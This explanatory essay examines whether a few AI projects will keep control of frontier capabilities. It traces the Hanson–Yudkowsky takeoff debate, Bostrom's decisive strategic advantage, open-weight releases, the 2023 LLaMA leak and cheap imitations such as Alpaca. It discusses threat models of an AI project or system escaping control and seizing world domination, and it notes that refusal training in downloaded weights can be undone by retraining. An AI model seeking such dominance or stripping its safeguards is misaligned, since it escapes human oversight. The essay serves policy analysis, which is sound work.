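# The Spread of Language Model Capabilities and the Assumption of a Few AI Projects

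## What the few-projects assumption claims

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. These models reached a wide public in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These systems can help people write malicious code or plan attacks, and some researchers fear that later ones could escape human control.

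The few-projects assumption is that a handful of identifiable projects will build the most capable AI, and that steering them is enough to prevent such harms. A project can be a company, a government laboratory or any other organised effort. Much early thinking about AI risk supposed that few organisations would ever have the money, chips and researchers to build the most capable systems, so a safety strategy could work by persuading, regulating or slowing those few.

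Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, treat an assumption as a condition that must hold for a policy proposal to work, and warn that a false assumption can undermine an entire framework. One proposal they analyze is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have placed safety duties on developers of models above a threshold of computing power, which makes sense only if the dangerous models come from those developers.

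People still propose plans of this kind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* lists the essay's three steps: independent evaluators with access to the laboratories, coordination among leading companies in democratic countries, and an international stage that includes authoritarian governments. Amodei also favours "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" because it would bind unwilling companies too; The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes the passage. The international stage implies that a list of American companies would be incomplete, but the plan still depends on being able to list the relevant companies.

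### Four claims inside one assumption

The entry claim is that only a handful of projects can reach the frontier first. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a model that was on the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary. The claim usually rests on the concentration of resources. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a small number of corporations and countries as controlling most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data that frontier work requires. "A handful" has no exact size, but the number probably matters less than whether someone could list the projects in advance and get a response from all of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". That sounds like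 more than a handful, but it is consistent with the entry claim, since many projects may be able to build what only a few could build first.

The persistence claim is that others will not match those projects for years. This matters because people could use those years to prepare. The preparation window is the period between a capability's first appearance and its availability to anyone, and cybersecurity is the clearest example of its use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the window as time for defenders with access to the best systems to act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

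The control claim is that rules applied to those projects reach every dangerous system. The word "every" makes it the most demanding of the four claims. It is also about systems, whereas the entry and persistence claims are about developers. Even if only one company could train a dangerous model, the control claim would be false if a copy of that model were running outside the company's control.

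The lead claim is that the front-runner will be far enough ahead to spend time on safety. Whether this is true depends on the size of the lead and how long the safety work takes. Six months may be enough to test a model against known attacks but far too short to solve an open research problem.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a single company makes every new advance and everyone else copies each one within four months, the entry claim is fully true but the persistence claim is false. The control claim is also false if the rules do not apply to some of the copiers. The company's lead is at most four months, which may or may not be enough. If instead three companies are within a week of each other and the rest of the world is five years behind, a regulator with authority over all three could do a great deal, but a company could not pause on its own and stay ahead.

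In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) consider a less artificial case, with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, an individual with a small one, and a capability that appears once a model performs well enough. As training gets cheaper, the investor reaches the capability first, then the company, then the individual, and by then the investor has something better. The entry claim holds throughout, but whether the persistence claim holds depends on how fast the cost falls. On control, Pilz and his co-authors conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

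Amodei made a similar argument about China in July 2026, keeping the entry claim but dropping the persistence claim. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he argued that training on the answers of American models cannot make Chinese models equal or superior to them, but can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.

### How developers make and serve a model

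The few-projects assumption depends on what one group has that another lacks. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes so that it makes fewer. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

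Pre-training is the first and expensive stage, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is essentially to predict the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Its scale is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish.

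Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct results in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check them. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training takes a lot of labour but only moderate computing power. Since January 2025, a growing share of progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models larger. A group that obtains a strong base model can therefore improve it considerably without repeating the most expensive stage.

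The developer then decides who gets access, and on what terms. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or through licensed partners. The user types into an application, or a program sends a request over an interface called an API. The model runs on the provider's computers, which send back only the answer. The provider can record the exchange, filter it, ban the user, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it a little further for their own purposes, without handing over the weights.

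An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users run it on their own machines or rented ones, and by default the developer doesn't see how they use it. "Open source" is a stricter term that normally also requires the training code and data and a permissive licence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the licence restricts its use. The paper adds that users still need expertise and enough computing power to run a model they have downloaded. The largest models won't run on an ordinary laptop, but a company or university can run them.

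### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are a computer file that other people can copy without asking. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which stops new downloads from those places but doesn't remove the copies people already have. Users can also share those copies directly against the developer's wishes, as they did with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that removal from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a motivated one can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

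Besides losing the power to withdraw the model, the developer cannot repair copies it does not run, so a flaw discovered later stays in every copy whose owner does not update it. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it is least likely to deter the people most inclined to them. Someone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training easily by continuing to train the model in the opposite direction. AISI describes the loss of these safeguards as permanent. Some monitoring remains possible where a commercial host runs the model for its customers, since the host knows which model it is running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such hosts. This kind of monitoring is not possible for a copy on a private server.

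Open-weight releases seriously weaken the control claim. A rule for closed models can still do some good after a harm comes to light, because the developer can block access, but a rule for open-weight models has to work before the release. *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*, a critical piece from the Spanish technology site Xataka, argues against Amodei's September essay that the owner of a closed model can certify its safety because the owner controls every copy, while the developer of an open one can promise nothing about what strangers do to their copies. Even if nine out of ten frontier developers keep their models closed, steering those nine no longer determines who can use a capability once the tenth publishes an equally capable model.

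### Lag and lead

Lag and lead are different measures, though people often speak of "the gap" as if there were only one. Lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its appearing in a given class of other models, such as open-weight models, Chinese models or models small enough for a home computer. Each class has its own lag. Lead is the time by which one project is ahead of its nearest competitor.

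AISI measures a lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the frontier closed model that scored about the same, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, makes similar comparisons of general ability and particular skills in *Open-weight models*, a collection it keeps updating. Release dates only approximate when a capability first exists, since companies use some models internally before releasing them.

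GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, shows how much the two quantities can differ. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google, produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. An equally good open-source model, from Meta, took 23 months. Treating the 23 months as OpenAI's lead would overstate that lead more than threefold.

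A project's lead on some capability cannot exceed the lag of any other developer's models on that capability, because the nearest competitor is by definition at least as close as anyone else. If a rival's open-weight model matches the capability after four months, the lead was four months or less. If open-weight models take two years, the lead could still have been much shorter, because a closed competitor may have been only a week behind.

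Different safety plans depend on different quantities. A company that stops to examine its model before going further uses up some of its lead. A hospital that patches its software before criminals get better tools depends on the lag of the models those criminals can obtain, and a company's long lead doesn't help the hospital if that company's weights leak.

### How capabilities spread

Capabilities spread from the frontier to everyone else in four ways. A developer can release its model's weights, or the weights can be leaked or stolen, and the recipient then has the finished model. Training also gets cheaper as better chips and methods raise compute efficiency, which is the model performance that a given sum spent on training compute buys. Rivals can reproduce a result independently, and a developer that does so within months without having led is called a fast follower. Finally, developers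 can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, though people also use the word loosely for any training on another model's answers.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* divides the channels slightly differently, with open publication, replication, theft and leaks of information as its main examples. A frontier developer has more control over some channels than others. It can decline to publish its weights and guard them against theft, but it cannot stop chips from improving, and rivals may independently discover methods it keeps secret. Distillation falls somewhere between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself. But it also works on closed models, because every answer they give users is possible training material for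 another developer.

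## Where the assumption came from, 2008–2022

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether a single AI project could pull so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it would happen by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own ability to improve itself.

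The number of leading AI projects determines whom a safety strategy has to reach. If one project wins outright, only the people building it need to get safety right, but persuading any small group of developers won't be enough if thousands advance together.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone which computer tools would matter, and he planned to use each generation of tools to build the next. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands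 of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Information leaks shrink the gap because rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. The gap grows when earlier wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other kind on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread with far less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the same picture as a series of inventions, from gears to steam engines to railways, each added by different people.

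Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added several more. He gave much of his attention to recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. An AI that improves its own design gets better at improving it. He argued that these gains would stay inside one project. AI programs in 2008 had very different architectures, so two programs that each learned about apples would store that knowledge in incompatible forms. Programmers could obtain data for a new system but not ready-made knowledge, and repeating the learning was easier than importing it. Improvements to one program's code would be just as hard to transfer. AIs would need to understand AI theory to translate such improvements for each other, and Yudkowsky thought the takeoff would already have started by then.

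Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible designs and then converge, and that commercial developers have more reason than academics to share standards. If AIs improved mainly by accumulating content on a common architecture, the whole sector might grow very fast, but "it gets pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". He thought the disagreement depended on how much architecture matters and how quickly a project could find new architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and he estimated that taking over the world would require more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought that estimate was far too high for the early part of the takeoff.

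Later developments fit Hanson's view better on the question of sharing. Most leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone can download a trained open-weight model and build on it, so the ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008 now exists. But Hanson also called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy", and language models have come much further by roughly that method than he expected.

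The two also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". His answer is an early version of the persistence claim, and it depends entirely on one project keeping its secrets.

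Yudkowsky's reasons for the entry claim differed from those people give today. He thought the winning project would depend on scarce insight rather than enormous sums of money, and that a small group of programmers would be enough to teach the system at first. On that view, nobody could have listed the relevant projects in advance, since any capable group might have the insight.

### Decisive strategic advantage

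The best-known account of a runaway leader is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the discussion page of an online reading group on the book, defines a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thought the leading project might get such an advantage and use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The spread of capabilities after the takeoff would then stop being a problem, because the winner could prevent it.

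*Superintelligence 6*, the group's page on the preceding chapter, gives Bostrom's simple model of how fast a system improves:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but the system itself supplies most of it after what Bostrom calls the crossover. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

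Bostrom compared these takeoff speeds with the usual gap between rivals in past technology races, which was a few months to a few years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. If a takeoff lasts a few days, a project that is one month ahead will finish before its nearest rival starts. If it lasts thirty years, a one-month lead hardly matters, and several projects will go through the takeoff together. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as a typical lead, so either outcome is possible.

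A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every two years, a project with a six-month lead is about 19 percent ahead. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. This is why Bostrom expected faster growth after the crossover to raise the leader's chances even without a fast takeoff. Grace noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. The leader therefore has to build most of its advantage after the crossover.

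Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more sceptical. A reader of the group's page discussed the estimate that a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm steal theirs. He took one exception seriously, a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of the world's wealth, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He agreed that very fast change could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but without such a jump he saw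 little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

By 2019 people were repeating this objection often enough that *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) opened with a paraphrase of it. The objection held that growth would be continuous, that trade and theft would spread it among many projects, and that coalitions would form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo disagreed and argued from historical analogies that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a rival six months behind is missing five years of progress at the old rate. But such a lead gives the front-runner more time for safety only if safety research speeds up as well.

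### Bostrom on openness

A lead also depends on what the leader publishes. When Bostrom considered this question, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences, and OpenAI had just started, with openness in its name. The AI safety community was divided over openness. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that it was justifiable to fear concentrating the power to build general AI and determine its values.

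Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) argued that openness would make the race to build the most advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom also explored this worry with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in a mathematical model of an AI race.

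A close race takes two options away from the leader: pausing, and accepting worse performance in exchange for safety. If a developer needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works, and a rival is only weeks behind, pausing to do that work means giving up the lead, possibly to someone less careful. Only a leader with a large margin could run a safe AI that is a hundred times slower than an unsafe one until it found a better method. Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger group would find it harder to agree to wait.

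He also saw much in favour of openness. It spreads existing technology cheaply, and he thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI. It lets outside researchers work directly on safety, where they might be especially useful because developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their systems can do but less about whether they are safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about safety. Competitors also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even when they lose.

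Bostrom's judgement depended on whose interests count. For people who care most about those alive now, faster progress is a strong argument for openness. For people who give future generations equal weight, he thought the more important effect was a harmful one, the loss of the option to slow down. He thought developers should share safety techniques in either case. He also suggested that a project could publish freely at first, when its results would spread anyway before the critical stage, and become secretive later, though a project that can do this has not really committed itself to sharing.

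Bostrom's definition of openness covered source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific ideas. It did not mention trained weights, which later became the easiest way to hand over a finished capability. He recognised that ideas travel with staff and interns, but his argument was mainly about what developers choose to publish. The persistence claim looks more secure if the leader can protect its lead by publishing less. He also noted that governments could control computing power to some extent, and more easily than a breakthrough in algorithms.

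### Language models make entry look expensive

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news, or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Before November, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own version of the full model. They estimated that this took about $50,000 of cloud computing.

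The staged release gave limited support to the control claim, since it showed that a developer could hold back a model while looking for misuse. The graduates' copy is evidence against the persistence claim, because it appeared only six months after OpenAI's announcement.

GPT-2 was cheap enough for two people with cloud credits to copy. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI gave reasons to expect that its successors would not be. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its training data and its training compute. For training compute the relationship was approximately

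L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. The improvement is small but predictable, so a company could estimate in advance what a larger model would gain.

These scaling laws suggested that a company could buy capability, which strengthened the entry claim, since few organisations could keep multiplying their spending by ten. They supported the lead claim less, because once OpenAI had published the relationship, any wealthy competitor knew what to buy. The persistence claim depended on whether a given result would stay expensive to achieve.

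In the same year Asya Bergal questioned the persistence claim directly in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. She was worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, she wrote, but smaller teams were "close behind" and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from motivated and well-funded opponents. More secrecy could also make it harder for them to recruit researchers.

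Bergal extrapolated this from how machine learning seemed to be progressing and did not measure the lag. The danger also depended on individuals getting much more computing power and on unsafe AGI being much easier to build than safe AGI. She had the impression that people working on AI risk paid more attention to a small number of actors with bad incentives, as in an arms race, than to this scenario. She proposed remedies including heavy investment in information security, and asked readers whether the scenario was worth taking seriously.

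GPT-3, by contrast, seemed to support the control claim. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and outside estimates put the cost of training it at several million dollars. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an API without releasing the weights, so the company could review applications and cut off customers who broke its rules. No other event of this period supported the claim as well, at least while nobody else offered an equivalent model without such rules.

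The 23-month wait for an equally good open-source model also made the persistence claim look plausible. DeepMind had Gopher after seven months but did not announce it until December 2021, so for a year outsiders had reason to think OpenAI was further ahead than it was.

### What strategists relied on at the end of 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it again kept the weights private and let the public use the model only through its own service. That July, BigScience, an international group of researchers, had released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights that anyone could download. But BLOOM was generally weaker than the best closed models, and few people had the hardware to run it. A strategist could reasonably have concluded that open models would stay well behind.

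Some plans also assumed that the leading projects could recognise each other and cooperate. OpenAI's Charter of 2018, for example, promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on the lead claim in August 2022. He imagined a company called Magma that was about to develop AI capable of transforming the world. Magma had between six months and two years before there was much chance of anyone else deploying such a system, and Karnofsky discussed how it might use that time to make its AI safe. He assumed this lead for the exercise and didn't present it as a forecast. In a companion post the next month, he added an imaginary international agency to monitor AI developers. This let Magma concentrate on its own system while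 the agency dealt with other developers, which would work only if the agency could find them.

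## The LLaMA leak and the first cheap imitations, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that banned commercial use. OpenAI had kept control of GPT-3 by keeping its weights private. Meta wanted outsiders to be able to study and alter its models, so it had to trust the people who received the weights.

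The arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the model on the anonymous forum 4chan. The link was to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. The person had received the model from Meta as an approved user, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its newsletter suggested that developers could hide an identifying mark in each copy of the weights, as the film industry does with the advance copies it sends to critics. This might deter approved users from leaking a model.

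In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. That process may not have been strict, since The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments that Meta had granted access without asking many questions.

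### What Meta had trained

LLaMA was unusually useful for its size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, a smaller model trained on more text does better than a larger one trained on less. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained small models well past the point that made the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. They trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, using only publicly available text.

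The largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Meta's paper gives no total in FLOP, but a common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token:

6 × (65.2 × 10^9 weights) × (1.4 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, took more than 10^25 FLOP, or at least 18 times as much.

Meta reported that the 13-billion model could run on a single graphics chip and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has more than ten times as many weights. The 65-billion model was roughly level with Chinchilla and PaLM, the strongest language models that DeepMind and Google had described in 2022. It was weaker on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, scoring 63.4 percent against 67.5 for Chinchilla and 69.3 for PaLM. The best score that Touvron and colleagues cited was 77.4, from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI soon reported 86.4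 for GPT-4. The leaked model was the strongest that the public could download, but it was clearly behind the frontier.

### From a data centre to a phone

The Decoder pointed out that the hardware needed for the largest versions was still beyond most hobbyists, but the smaller versions reached home computers within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor. It uses quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. At 16 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 13 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it needs a little over 3 gigabytes, which fits on most laptops, and its answers are only slightly worse.

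The programmer Simon Willison kept a day-by-day record in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 12 March another developer released a tool that installed and started LLaMA with two short commands. On 13 March someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later someone else reported one second per token on an older Pixel 5. These people made an existing model easier to run, which they could do without training one themselves and without Meta's help or permission.

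### Alpaca

The original LLaMA was a base model that often ignored instructions, so it was a poor substitute for ChatGPT. On 13 March a Stanford University group published an unusually cheap post-training method in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023).

They began with 175 tasks, each with an instruction and an answer written by people. They showed examples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write more. It produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500 in API fees. The group then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

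Alpaca's seed tasks and basic method came from *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which researchers had a plain pre-trained model write its own exercises, filtered them, and trained the same model on the ones they kept. The Stanford group had a stronger model write the exercises instead, so Alpaca was a case of distillation in the loose sense.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The students were surprised by the result but warned that the test was small and that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

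The group allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors. It soon took its public demonstration offline, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. But it had already published the data and the training method, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the training.

The $600 total leaves out pre-training, the most expensive step. Meta had spent 82,432 chip-hours pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model, more than 3,400 times the 24 chip-hours it took to fine-tune Alpaca. Alpaca showed that a small group could cheaply turn a good base model into an assistant, but it gave no evidence that such a group could produce the base model.

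Still, the price alarmed people who had expected post-training to protect the leading companies. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the low cost and borrowed training data together threatened companies like OpenAI, and he expected more such projects.

Imitations of ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the leak. On 30 March, a team from several universities released Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned for about $300 on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Because the conversations were already public, the team did not have to query OpenAI's API. It claimed that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. On 3 April, the University of California, Berkeley, released Koala, which cost about $100 to train. In more than half of the comparisons,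 people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

### "We have no moat"

In an internal memo in early April, an engineer at Google concluded from these projects that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, in Warren Buffett's sense of a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away from a company's business. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, and said that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*.

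Sernau conceded that Google's models were still slightly better, but thought the gap was closing very quickly. He wrote that outside developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He mentioned a Pixel 6 producing five tokens a second, about a month after the first user had waited 26 seconds for a single token.

His explanation relied heavily on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model contain tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million numbers each. LoRA represents the change to each table as the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000 numbers, 256 times fewer. A hobbyist could train these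 overnight on a gaming graphics card and share the small file without sharing Meta's weights. Others could add their own changes on top. Sernau thought that many such improvements, made quickly and in parallel, would soon outweigh the advantage of starting with a larger model.

He inferred that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He thought secrecy would not help, since researchers regularly left Google for its competitors. He also thought that tightly controlling a closed model did little for safety, because anyone planning a forbidden use could turn to an open one. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and to lead the open community, as Meta was now doing by accident.

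Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. The memo's evidence on quality was thin. Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect, and most of his examples were improvements to a base model that Meta had paid for. His point about control needed much less evidence, because a spammer can use a free model that is worse than ChatGPT as long as it writes passable spam.

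### The Berkeley test

Later in May, the seven people who had built Koala and one additional colleague published a test of whether imitation worked as well as it seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), they fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Most of this material came from conversations and answers, on a wide range of subjects, that other people had already collected or posted online.

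About 70 paid workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 requests without knowing which answer was which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, training on the broad imitation data did not improve the base model's score on any standard test of knowledge or programming, and sometimes lowered it.

The pattern appears in results on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

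| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 examples resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitations had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81 percent of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list 83 percent of the time when given the same request again. In one example, the imitation answered a technical question about machine learning in the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT, but its answer was completely wrong. Workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. Alpaca's 90 to 89 result probably has the same weakness, since it also came from people choosing the answer they preferred.

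Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that light fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Larger base models steadily improved the results, while more imitation data hardly helped. A company with a much better base model therefore had an advantage that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could not remove. But if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily copy the manner and behaviour of the other's assistant.

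The right-hand column of the table is less reassuring, because a small set of examples on one kind of task closed most of the gap on that task. A person who wants help with a single harmful activity may therefore not need a model that matches ChatGPT overall. The team acknowledged that the tests covered only simple ways of collecting data and models of up to 13 billion weights. The question of how much imitation can achieve reopened in 2025, because training on a small number of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that later models write out before answering, could improve a strong base model on hard mathematics.

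### The reactions, and which claims survived

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the leak in his newsletter on 6 March. He argued that the abilities of these models were largely unknown, so each widely distributed model raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability. CyberScoop quotes him describing a race to the bottom "from maximal control to maximal diffusion", in which Meta used openness to distinguish itself from its rivals. Clark expected the policy debate to turn towards controlling the spread of models and of the computers that train them.

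The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo thought such control was already impossible. In *Open-Source LLMs*, posted to Schneier on Security on 2 June, they wrote that too many people in too many countries were now altering language models for any government to dictate what research they did. Governments could offer incentives to the new developers or regulate how people used the models, though only law-abiding users would comply with the rules. Schneier and Waldo welcomed much of this shift because it took power away from a few corporations.

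Part of their case was that open models performed nearly as well as the largest ones, which the Berkeley test contradicts. They were right that a rule for Google and OpenAI would not reach someone altering LLaMA at home. But they moved too quickly from altering a model to training a new one, which is a different activity. A government could still regulate the few organisations able to pre-train strong base models.

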